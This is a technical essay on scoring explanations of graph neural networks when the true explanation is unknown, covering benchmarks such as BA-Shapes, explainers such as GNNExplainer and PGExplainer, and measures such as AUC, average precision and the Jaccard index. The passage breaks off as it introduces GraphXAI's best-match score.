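# Scoring explanations of AI models when the true explanation is unknown

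## What an explanation is and why its correctness is hard to check

In machine learning, an explanation is an account of which parts of an input led a trained model to a particular output. An explainer is a method that takes the model and one of its outputs and scores the parts of the input by importance, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the atoms of a molecule. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists different reasons people want these scores, including checking whether a model depends on something irrelevant (in one case, a watermark), looking for associations that science has missed, and finding what a person could change to get a different outcome, such as a loan.

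Explainers often give conflicting results. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four popular explainers on one diabetes prediction by a neural network. SHAP treated the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients treated it as evidence for diabetes. We can't decide which to believe by comparing each with the correct explanation, because nobody has the correct explanation.

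### Graph neural networks

Much of the work on this problem concerns graph neural networks, which take as input a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Molecules fit this format well, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached to one of the carbons. A graph neural network could take this molecule and output the probability that it is toxic, or more narrowly that it is mutagenic, meaning it damages DNA.

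The network works by passing messages. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describe it. In every round, each atom receives a message from each atom it shares a bond with, and the network uses those messages to update the atom's numbers. Fey, Sunil and colleagues (2025), in *PyG 2.0*, a paper on a widely used software library for these networks, give a general formula for one round, which comes to two steps:

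$$m_{w \to v} = g(h_w, h_v, b_{wv}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = f\Big(h_v, \bigoplus_{w \in N(v)} m_{w \to v}\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the list for atom $v$ before the round and $h_v^{\text{new}}$ is the list after it, $N(v)$ is the set of the atom's neighbours, $b_{wv}$ describes the bond between $w$ and $v$, and $m_{w \to v}$ is the message from $w$ to $v$. The function $g$ computes the messages and $f$ updates the list; both are learned in training. The operation $\bigoplus$ combines messages regardless of their order, such as a sum. After the last round, the network pools the lists of all the atoms and turns the result into a probability.

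In nitrobenzene, one round mixes the oxygens' numbers into the nitrogen's, and a second round carries them to the ring. By the time the network produces its probability, each atom's contribution has spread over much of the molecule.

### From importance scores to a chosen subset

An explainer for a graph neural network returns a mask, which gives each element an importance score. An element may be a node, an edge or a single node feature. In PyG, the explainer multiplies the mask into the network, so a low score weakens a message or a feature. It can then adjust the mask until only the necessary information gets through.

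A mask ranks elements, but people often want a subset, such as the atoms that explain a prediction. Turning the ranking into a subset requires deciding which elements to keep. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways: keeping everything above a threshold, or keeping the top $k$ elements.

The choice of cut-off can matter a lot. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, trained networks on molecules whose labels followed a known rule, such as "contains a phenyl ring". For one such molecule, the explainer gave the six ring atoms scores of 0.29, 0.29, 0.28, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, and the next atom 0.03, so the ring atoms were correctly ranked highest. Keeping the top six atoms recovers the whole ring, but keeping only atoms that score above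 0.1 loses half of it, even though the network and explainer are the same. Similarly, in *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, results on movie reviews were less stable when the mean score was used as the cut-off than when the scores were left uncut.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

The ground truth for an explanation is the set of elements the model actually relied on, whether or not anyone knows them. It can remain unknown even when every weight in a neural network is open to inspection. The weights determine what the network outputs for each possible input, but knowing those outputs is different from knowing which parts of one input mattered.

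Haufe and colleagues give a small example in which an instrument reading $X_1$ equals the quantity of interest $Y$ minus a nuisance $X_2$ that is unrelated to $Y$. The best linear model adds the two inputs with equal weight, because $X_1 + X_2 = Y$. If $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 5, then $X_1$ is −4 and the model outputs −4 + 5 = 1. Whether the model "uses" $X_2$ depends on how $X_2$ changes. Changing it by hand while holding $X_1$ fixed changes the output by the same amount. But when $X_2$ varies as it does in the world, $X_1$ moves the other way and the output stays the same. Similarly, in practice, a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, yet a good model may still need age to correct for the way blood pressure rises over a lifetime.

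Knowing a graph classifier's complete logic is not enough to single out one correct explanation of it. Azzolin and colleagues consider a classifier that outputs yes whenever a graph has at least one edge. If the explanation for a triangle should be the smallest part that produces the same answer by itself, any one of the three edges will do, so there are three equally correct explanations. If it should be a part whose removal can change the answer, only all three edges together qualify, because removing fewer leaves at least one edge. The researchers call these requirements sufficiency and necessity, and they prove that a single-edge explanation of this classifier gets a faithfulness score of zero when a measure requires both.

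Somebody therefore has to choose what "mattered" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between explainers to such choices, including what the absence of a feature means and what the prediction should be compared with. For an atom, absence could mean deleting it along with its bonds, swapping it for a carbon, or setting its numbers to zero, and each could lead to a different score. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Haufe and colleagues complain that explainers often come without a definition of the right answer, so the choice of algorithm determines which problem gets solved.

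Even once "explanation" has been defined, the true explanation for a large network is rarely available. *Zorro* (2021), which introduced an explainer for graph networks, likens collecting the true explanation to asking the model what it was thinking, which it calls "an impossibility and hence a dilemma".

### Three questions about one molecule

Much confusion in this field comes from running together three questions:

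- Which parts of the molecule did the model rely on?
- Which parts determine the molecule's true label in the world?
- Which parts would a chemist point to?

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguished explaining the model from explaining the world. They compared two ways of computing the same kind of importance score on a credit-risk problem and a biological discovery problem. A different one worked better on each, so neither was right in general. The chemist's opinion may match neither the model nor the world, since chemists can be wrong about the world and have no special access to the network.

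Mutagenicity data show how the answers differ. Given a benzene ring with a nitro group at one end and an amino group (a nitrogen with two hydrogens) at the other, a chemist would probably point to the whole molecule as the explanation. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) lists nitro groups and aromatic amines among the direct warning signs, with ring systems as supporting features. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) cites 39 structural patterns that earlier work linked to mutagenicity.

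The labels in a standard dataset of 4,337 molecules have a narrower cause. According to *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), the amino group needs activation by enzymes to reach its full mutagenic potency, and the dataset covers only tests without that activation. The amino group therefore has very little influence on the labels, and the one pattern that separates the classes is a nitro group on a benzene ring. (In a living body, where such enzymes are present, the amino group may matter a good deal. "The true label in the world" already hides a choice about which test counts.)

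*GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports an experiment on a network trained on mutagenicity data. The researchers built 6,000 artificial graphs, 1,000 for each number of nitro groups from zero to five, and the network's confidence in the label "mutagen" rose with the number. In this experiment, the network seems to respond to the nitro group, with no sign that the ring is needed. The chemist, however, marks the nitro group, the amino group and the ring, while the labels depend on the nitro group and the ring. These findings come from separate studies, and a different network trained on the same molecules might well rely on something else.

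McCloskey and colleagues provide a clearer example of a model departing from the rule behind its labels, because they wrote the rule themselves. A molecule counted as binding to the protein ADRB2 only if it contained a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged amine. They labelled about 15,000 molecules this way and trained a network that separated binders from non-binders perfectly on held-out molecules. Yet the explainer consistently highlighted only the amine. When the researchers altered a molecule so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the network still gave it a 0.995 probability of binding. The explainer was apparently right about the network, which had not learned the rule. One altered molecule cannot prove that the network used only the amine, but it does show that a network can classify held-out molecules perfectly without having learned the intended rule.

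### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model really relied on, and plausible if it matches what a person expects or what a benchmark has labelled as important. The ADRB2 explanation seems to have been faithful, but a chemist who knew the rule would have found it implausible. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can hide a model's dependence on a spurious correlation. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg, whose 2020 paper is the usual source for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

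To have something to compare explanations with, a benchmark's builders label a set of elements as important. Papers very often call this reference explanation the "ground truth", which is misleading because it usually answers the question about the world or the question about the chemist. *NICE* (2026) still scores explainers on the 4,337 molecules, using nitro and amino groups as the "ground-truth explanations". If a network ignores the amino group, as the labels strongly encourage, an explainer that reports this correctly will score lower.

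Usage is not settled either. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) measures agreement with a known pattern in artificial data and calls the result plausibility. Under the definitions on a reference page from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the same comparison would count as fidelity, its word for faithfulness, if the way the data were made allows only one valid reason for each label. The page reserves plausibility for labels that come from human judgement. The first usage is more cautious, because even a perfectly controlled dataset does not establish what the network learned from it.

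Inspecting explanations by eye does not solve these problems. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, illustrates this with a heat map over a picture of a bird. The model's logic may be sound or flawed, and the heat map may or may not be faithful to that logic, giving four combinations. A viewer who judges by whether the map looks sensible reaches the correct conclusion in only one of them.

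### What a stand-in can offer

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave an early general account of why ground truth for benchmarking explanations is rarely available. Explanations are used in widely varied situations, and people's judgements of them are highly subjective. They distinguished an explanation's fidelity to the model from its persuasiveness to people, and warned that people may prefer explanations that are not faithful. The problem has persisted, and Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of roughly 300 papers proposing new explainers, one in three of which relied entirely on anecdotal examples to evaluate them.

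Researchers who do measure correctness use a proxy, and most proxies belong to one of two families. One compares the explanation with labels, typically by grading it as a classifier that sorts elements into important and unimportant. Rawal and colleagues object that a molecule's label stays the same whichever network is under study, so explanations of two networks that work in entirely different ways are graded against the same labels. The other family alters the input and observes the output, for example by removing the atoms that the explainer marked and checking whether the prediction changes. This does test the network itself, but a molecule with atoms missing may be unlike anything in the network's training data, in which case the network's response may reveal little about how it treats real molecules.

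A score of either kind can still help compare explainers on the same network and data, and identify one that does no better than chance. It can't show that an explanation of a new molecule is correct, and it may not hold even for a similar task. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, Integrated Gradients scored 0.88 on one artificial task and 0.22 on another when applied to one standard type of graph network. On this scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, so at 0.22 the explainer mostly ranked the labelled nodes below the others. Either it explained the network incorrectly or the network had found another way to solve the task, and the score alone doesn't show which.

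## Treating an explanation as a classifier of important edges

The usual way of grading an explanation against labels began in 2019 with *GNNExplainer*, in which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues proposed a method for explaining any graph neural network. To show that it beat the alternatives, they built artificial graphs, planted in them the pattern that decides each label, and took that pattern as the reference explanation. They then treated explaining as a binary classification of edges. The true label is "important" for edges inside the planted pattern and "unimportant" for all others, and the explainer's importance scores are the predictions. An explainer is rated by how well its scores separate the two groups.

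### Houses planted in a random graph

Their best-known dataset, BA-Shapes, is one large graph whose nodes the network classifies. (A network that classifies nodes skips the pooling step and makes each prediction from the node's own list of numbers.) The base graph has 300 nodes linked by the Barabási–Albert procedure, which adds nodes one at a time and favours links to nodes that already have many. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes of this base graph. A house is a motif, a small pattern planted in a larger graph, and its five nodes and six edges form a square with a triangular roof. Ying and colleagues then added 0.1N random edges as noise, which comes to 70 if N is the number of nodes.

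Each node belongs to one of four classes: the top of a house, the middle, the bottom, or not in a house. The nodes contain no information of their own, so the network can classify them only by the shape of the graph around them. For a node in a house, the reference explanation is that house's six edges.

The other three datasets are variations on this design. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and gives the nodes random features. It has eight classes because the network must also predict which of the two communities a node belongs to. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a balanced binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches 3-by-3 grids to the same kind of tree. In both, the network only has to predict whether a node is in a motif.

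### What GNNExplainer looks for

GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that keeps the network's prediction likely. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all, so the method learns a mask over the edges, adjusting it to minimise

$$-\log P(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X) + \text{penalties}$$

where $y$ is the class the network predicted, $A$ records which nodes are linked, $X$ holds the node features, $M$ holds one learned number per edge, $\sigma$ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the edges by the results. The first term is small when the network still gives class $y$ a high probability on the weakened graph. The penalties push the mask to be small and its values to be close to 0 or 1. The values of $\sigma(M)$ at the end are the importance scores.

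This objective does not refer to the house. GNNExplainer looks for edges that sustain the prediction, and the benchmark then checks whether those edges belong to the house. The check uses only the scores and the labels, without running the network.

Ying and colleagues compared their method with two others. The gradient method scores an edge by how much a slight change in its weight would change the network's loss. The attention method works only on networks that learn a weight for each edge, and it averages those weights over layers to get the importance scores. Ying and colleagues had to train a separate network for the attention method, so it explained a different model from the other two methods.

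| Method | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| Gradient | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.667 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |

The table is now mostly of historical interest, since later researchers took its bottom row as the baseline to beat. The improvement of up to 43.0% cited in the paper's abstract compares its method's 0.875 on Tree-Grid with attention's 0.612. The improvement over the gradient method there is 31%.

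### How PGExplainer fixed the recipe

Ying and colleagues reported "explanation accuracy" without giving a formula for it. A year later, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) spelled out the procedure in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. Their paper introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to score edges for many predictions, whereas GNNExplainer starts afresh for each one. For the evaluation, they counted edges inside motifs as positive and all other edges as negative, and used AUC as the metric.

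AUC is short for the area under the ROC curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive edge outscores a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{n \in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_p = s_n]\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the set of positive edges, $N$ the set of negative ones, and $s$ an edge's importance score. Suppose the six edges of a house get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four other edges get 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each house edge with each outside edge gives 24 pairs. The house edge at 0.6 scores below the outside edge at 0.65, and the house edge at 0.3 scores below the outside edges at 0.65 and 0.4. The house edge scores higher in the other 21 pairs, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. The AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, which is a large part of its appeal.

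PGExplainer scored 0.963 on BA-Shapes, 0.945 on BA-Community, 0.987 on Tree-Cycles and 0.907 on Tree-Grid. Beside these, Luo and colleagues printed GNNExplainer's scores, and all four match the 2019 table to the third decimal. A peer reviewer, in NeurIPS's reviews of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), asked why AUC had replaced the accuracy of the GNNExplainer paper, and why only PGExplainer's results came with standard deviations. The likely answer to both questions is that Luo and colleagues copied the older numbers, taking the 2019 "accuracy" to have been AUC all along. (They also swapped the attention and gradient scores on Tree-Grid. The 2024 journal version of the paper, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, puts them back.)

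Other researchers adopted the evaluation method with few changes. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports AUC on Tree-Cycles for networks trained in a new way. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses all four of the 2019 datasets, and *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) still measures explanation accuracy as AUC over edges. Tortorella (2025) complains that graph benchmarks are still limited to simplistic synthetic datasets and a few tasks curated by experts.

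### The same explainer, very different scores

GNNExplainer gets quite different scores in different papers, even though many of them use the same datasets and the same metric. Two teams recomputed its scores while examining how the field evaluates explanations: Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, and Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. The table shows their AUCs beside others.

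| Source | Network explained | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | their own design | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Himmelhuber and colleagues | plain graph convolutional network | 0.93 to 0.98, by node class | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | the 2019 design, retrained | 0.99 | not tested |
| *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* | plain graph convolutional network | 0.742 | 0.540 |
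| *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* | meta-trained networks | not listed | 0.47 to 0.55 |

On Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer goes from nearly perfect to no better than chance when the plain network replaces the 2019 design. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* attributes GNNExplainer's low scores to the plain network, which generally classifies worse. Lower accuracy could partly explain the drop on Tree-Cycles, where test accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.94. But it doesn't explain GNNExplainer's drop from 0.925 to 0.742 on BA-Shapes, where the plain network was more accurate than the 2019 design (1.00 against 0.97). PGExplainer's score on BA-Shapes rose from 0.963 to 0.999.

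An AUC of 0.948 for GNNExplainer describes the explainer combined with one trained network, one copy of a dataset and one piece of scoring code. Standard deviations don't necessarily show how the score would vary if these changed. Luo and colleagues ran PGExplainer ten times per dataset but trained one network for the explainers to share, so their error bars presumably reflect variation between runs of the explainer, not between trained networks.

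### What the recipe leaves open

The dataset itself also varies between versions. DGL, another software library for graph networks, sets the default noise in its *BAShapeDataset* to 0.01, where the 2019 description has 0.1. PyG's version, as packaged in Debian's *ba_shapes.py*, adds no random edges. The sizes that Luo and colleagues report also fit the 2019 description badly. They list 4,110 edges for BA-Shapes, apparently counting each edge in both directions, which makes 2,055 distinct edges. A base graph with five links per new node, plus the houses and their attachments, accounts for 2,035 of those, leaving 20 random edges instead of the 70 that the description implies. Their Tree-Cycles has 871 nodes, which matches a 511-node tree with 60 rings instead of the 80 described.

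The score also depends on which edges are in the candidate pool. A network with three rounds of message passing can only use what lies within three steps of a node, which Ying and colleagues call the node's computation graph. Wang and colleagues count about 739 edges in this neighbourhood on average in BA-Shapes, and they score only those edges. Including the rest of the graph would make the test much easier. Suppose that 700 negative edges lie inside the neighbourhood and 3,300 outside, and that the explainer's AUC inside is 0.75. The outside edges can't affect the prediction, so the explainer should give them all zero, which ranks them below every house edge. The AUC over the whole graph is then (0.75 × 700 + 3,300) / 4,000, or about 0.96, even though the explainer ranks the edges inside the neighbourhood no better than before.

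A whole-graph pool can also make the score too low. PyG's file stores a single list of labels in which the edges of all 80 houses are positive. Scoring one node's explanation against that entire list would penalize the explainer for missing 474 edges in the other 79 houses, even though those edges have no bearing on the node.

A benchmark's results usually cover many nodes. One can compute an AUC for each node and average them, or pool all the edges and compute a single AUC. The two results can differ sharply. Suppose an explainer gives house edges 0.9 and other edges 0.6 for one node, but 0.5 and 0.2 for another. Each node has a perfect AUC of 1. When the edges are pooled, the second node's house edges score below the first node's other edges, and the AUC falls to 0.75 if all four groups of edges are the same size. Neither Ying and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues state which method they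 used. The choice could well affect the comparison between their explainers. GNNExplainer fits each mask separately, so its scores need not be on a common scale across nodes, whereas PGExplainer produces all its scores with one network.

AUC also needs at least one positive edge, so it can't score explanations of some predictions. In BA-Shapes, the 300 nodes of the base graph aren't part of a house, so an explainer could invent a convincing pattern for every one of them without lowering its AUC. Luo and colleagues left out the non-mutagenic molecules in their chemistry dataset for the same reason. PyG's file marks only 60 nodes for explanation, one from each of 60 houses, always the middle node that ties the house to the base graph. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's average AUC was 0.98 for top and middle nodes and 0.93 for bottom nodes, so the choice of nodes can shift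 a result by several points. It is also unclear whether to score misclassified nodes, since the house explains the right label and there is little reason to expect it to explain a wrong one.

GNNExplainer has a setting for how large the explanation may be, and on the synthetic datasets Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the reference explanation. Himmelhuber and colleagues correctly object that this gives the explainer information nobody would have in practice. How much this matters depends on the metric. AUC is computed from the ranking of the whole mask, regardless of where anyone cuts it, so knowing the size mainly improves the published pictures and any score computed after a cut. The effect on those scores can be large. In Himmelhuber and colleagues' tests, keeping 20 edges instead of the usual 6 raised the share of ring edges recovered from 0.52 to 0.97.

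The choice I would least have expected to matter is how the scores get cleaned up before ranking.

Gradients can be negative and very small. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2019 code took the gradients' absolute values and passed them through a sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves order, so in exact arithmetic it would not change the AUC. In single-precision arithmetic, however, gradients of 0.00000001 and 0.00000002 both become exactly 0.5, so they can no longer be ranked. By varying the sigmoid's steepness and a threshold for tiny values, Wang and colleagues could move the gradient method's AUC on BA-Shapes anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0. The 0.882 in the 2019 table, which Luo and colleagues reused, is therefore weak evidence of how good gradients are.

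### The assumption behind the labels

The labels come from whoever planted the houses. The argument for applying them to a particular network is that the houses determine the classes and the network predicts the classes almost perfectly (Luo and colleagues report test accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on the four node datasets), so it must be using the houses. Scoring explanations against these labels requires a slightly stronger assumption, that the network relies on all six edges of the house and on nothing outside it.

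A network could classify many BA-Shapes nodes correctly without recognising a house. In PyG's version, each new node of the base graph is added with five links, so nearly every base node has at least five, while no house node has more than four. A network that can count a node's links could therefore tell house nodes from base nodes. It could also pick out the middle nodes, because they have three or four links and the top and bottom nodes have two. A faithful explanation of such a network would mark the links around the node. For the middle node that joins the house to the base graph, these include the joining link, which the benchmark labels unimportant, and leave out the link between the two bottom nodes, which it labels important. Real networks may do something similar. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that theirs could usually classify middle nodes from the square or the triangle alone.

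A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the house. Wang and colleagues tracked AUC on BA-Shapes during training and found that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already scored well when the network had barely started to learn. This may be because the house is always close to the node being explained. At least five of its six edges touch either that node or one of its neighbours, and the sixth is only one step further away. Most of the other candidate edges lie further out than the node's neighbours, so an explainer that ranked edges by their closeness to the node, without using the network, would usually score well too.

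## Choosing the accuracy measure and the cut-off

An AUC summarises how an explainer ranks all the candidate edges, but people reading an explanation usually look only at the few edges at the top. Two explainers with almost the same AUC can differ completely in those top edges. Researchers can use several other measures, and the choice can change which explainer scores best.

Suppose a prediction has 100 candidate edges and the benchmark labels six of them important. Explainer A puts five of the labelled edges at ranks 1 to 5 and the sixth at rank 60. Explainer B puts all six at ranks 11 to 16.

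### Three ways to score a ranking

**AUC** is the fraction of pairs of one labelled and one unlabelled edge in which the labelled edge ranks higher. Six labelled and 94 unlabelled edges make 564 pairs. A ranks five labelled edges above all 94 unlabelled ones, which gives 5 × 94 = 470 correctly ordered pairs. It ranks the sixth below 54 unlabelled edges and above 40, which adds 40 more, so A's AUC is 510/564, or 0.904. B ranks all six labelled edges below the same ten unlabelled edges and above the other 84, so its AUC is 6 × 84 / 564 = 504/564, or 0.894.

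**Precision and recall among the top k.** Precision is the share of the kept edges that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled edges that the explainer kept. If each explainer keeps its top six, A gets five right, a precision of 0.83, and B gets none right. Recall equals precision here because the number kept equals the number labelled. If each kept ten, A would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.83.

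To compute **average precision**, one goes down the ranking, calculates the precision so far at each labelled edge, and averages the results. For A the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6/60, which average to 5.1/6 = 0.85. For B they are 1/11, 2/12, 3/13, 4/14, 5/15 and 6/16, which average to 0.25. Papers often call this the area under the precision-recall curve, though the two can differ slightly depending on how one joins the points.

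So a gap of 0.01 in AUC becomes a gap of 0.60 in average precision. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive a pair of formulas that show why. For a single list of edges they come to

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{w_i}{n}, \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{w_i}{r_i}$$

where $m$ is the number of labelled edges, $n$ the number of unlabelled ones, $r_i$ the rank of labelled edge $i$, and $w_i$ the number of unlabelled edges above it. Both measures count the wrong edges above each right one. AUC divides that count by all the wrong edges there are, and average precision divides it by how far down the list the reader has come. B has ten wrong edges above its first right one. That is only 10/94 of the wrong edges, but it is 10/11 of what a reader has seen by then.

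Mistakes near the top of the ranking therefore usually affect average precision more, while AUC counts mistakes equally at every rank. Moving A's last edge up one place, from rank 60 to 59, raises A's AUC by 1/564, and moving B's first edge from rank 11 to 10 raises B's AUC by the same amount. But the move in B adds over five times as much average precision as the move in A (0.0015 against 0.0003).

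### Why AUC looks generous when labelled edges are rare

Suppose the example had 940 unlabelled edges instead of 94, and B put 100 of them ahead of its six labelled ones. The fraction of wrong edges ahead is the same, so the AUC is still 0.894. But average precision falls from 0.25 to 0.03, and a reader has to get through 100 wrong edges before reaching a right one.

BA-Shapes is close to this situation. A node's neighbourhood has about 739 edges, six of which are in its house. An AUC of 0.95 therefore means that about 37 unlabelled edges rank above the average house edge, which would be a poor explanation to show anyone.

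Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give a smaller example in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. A classifier catches 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, its precision drops to 0.33, although the two rates plotted on the ROC curve stay the same.

Real scores show the same gap. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) trained a graph network to find circuits, the subsets of a model's internal connections that produce a given behaviour. In the 16 test cases, where the correct circuit was known, the median circuit contained 5.7% of the edges, almost the same share as in the 100-edge example. The network's median AUC was 0.946, but when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit had, its median precision was 0.534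 and its median recall was 0.462. Two rival methods, ACDC and EAP, did better on both despite slightly lower median AUCs.

McDermott and colleagues argue that rare positives alone are no reason to care more about the top of a list, and that what matters is how somebody will use the list. They therefore disagree with the reasoning behind the usual advice, which is to switch to precision and recall whenever positives are rare. Himmelhuber and colleagues give this advice for evaluating graph explanations, and *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* (2025) calls average precision "more appropriate in highly imbalanced settings". McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers for the claim and found that authors often make it without a citation, or credit it to papers that don't contain it.

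I think they are right, and for explanations their argument mostly supports the same choice, because people read explanations from the top. But their simulations also suggest a risk in pooling edges from many graphs. One group had positives at a rate of 5% and another at 1%. Choosing changes that raised the overall area under the precision-recall curve favoured the first group, and in one set-up made the ranking within the second group worse. If graphs differ in how many of their edges have labels, a pooled average precision could likewise favour explainers that do well on the densely labelled ones.

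AUC can also be a problem in practice, because in principle it needs no cut-off, but some evaluations build the ROC curve from only a few. Tan and colleagues' main results use ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. When they recomputed AUC with every available threshold, ACDC moved into first place, with a median of 0.979, and their adaptation of PGExplainer fell from 0.950 to 0.887.

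Ties can matter as much. Some explainers return only a yes or no for each edge. If one marks five of the six labelled edges and nothing else, the sixth ties with all 94 unlabelled edges. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 517/564, or 0.917, while counting ties as losses gives 470/564, or 0.833. Saito and Rehmsmeier report that plotting tools normally use one of these two methods. The formula in *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) counts only strict wins, so taken literally it would give zero to an explainer that scored every node the same.

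### Scoring a chosen subset

If the explanation is a set of edges, the natural question is how well that set overlaps with the labelled one. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both sets by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts labelled edges that the explainer kept, $FP$ counts unlabelled edges that it kept, and $FN$ counts labelled edges that it missed. Wrong edges and missing edges both lower the score. F1, another common measure, equals $2J/(1+J)$, so it ranks the explanations of any one prediction in the same order as $J$.

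With the top six edges, A's Jaccard index is 5/(5 + 1 + 1) = 0.71 and B's is 0. With the top 25, A has five labelled edges, 20 wrong ones and one missing, which gives 5/26 = 0.19. B has all six labelled edges and 19 wrong ones, which gives 6/25 = 0.24. B's score is now higher than A's, and it is the highest possible, because any explainer that must keep 25 edges will include at least 19 wrong ones.

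Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the cut-off. A is ahead at sizes below 15, the two tie at 15, and B is ahead from 16 until A reaches its last labelled edge at 60.

| Measure | A | B | Random ranking, on average | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.904 | 0.894 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Average precision | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Precision, top 6 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Jaccard, top 6 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
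| Jaccard, top 25 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5, however rare the labels are. For average precision, Saito and Rehmsmeier give the share of positives as the baseline, which would be 0.06 here. That baseline holds for long lists, but with only 100 edges the mean is closer to 0.10, because a labelled edge that lands near the top by luck adds a high precision value to the average. An average precision of 0.25 is well above chance in this example, but would be below chance on a graph where half the edges had labels.

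Plain accuracy, the share of edges classified correctly, is nearly useless when labels are rare. In the example, an explainer that marks nothing gets 94%, while B's top six edges get 88%. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.groundtruth_metrics* still returns accuracy by default, along with precision, recall, F1 and AUC. It also thresholds the mask at 0.5 by default. On McCloskey and colleagues' phenyl-ring molecule, where no atom scored above 0.29, it would return a perfect AUC and a recall of zero.

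Groß and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by keeping as many nodes as the reference explanation contains. Then a score of 1 is always possible, and it requires an exact match. They use this Jaccard index as their main measure and report AUC for comparison with older work. On graphs with a planted five-node motif, Integrated Gradients beat GNNExplainer on AUC, 0.89 to 0.82, but trailed it on Jaccard, 0.54 to 0.57. The Jaccard difference is far smaller than the spread between runs (0.12 and 0.14), so the safest reading is that a clear lead on AUC disappeared. (Jaccard values also look harsher than they are. Getting four of five nodes right gives 4/6, or 0.67.)

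Evaluations of text explanations use the same measures. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) scores word rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve and chosen words by F1. It also offers a version of F1 that counts a marked passage as a match if it overlaps the human-marked one by more than 50%, measured by the Jaccard index. With this cut-off, a 51% overlap counts the same as a perfect one, while a 49% overlap counts as a miss.

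### GraphXAI's best-match score

A single reference explanation is too strict when several would do. A molecule may have two benzene rings, and either one is enough to justify the label "contains benzene". Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, built a benchmark library called GraphXAI that allows for this. Its accuracy score compares the explanation $M^p$ with every reference explanation $M^g$ in a set $\zeta$ and keeps the best result:

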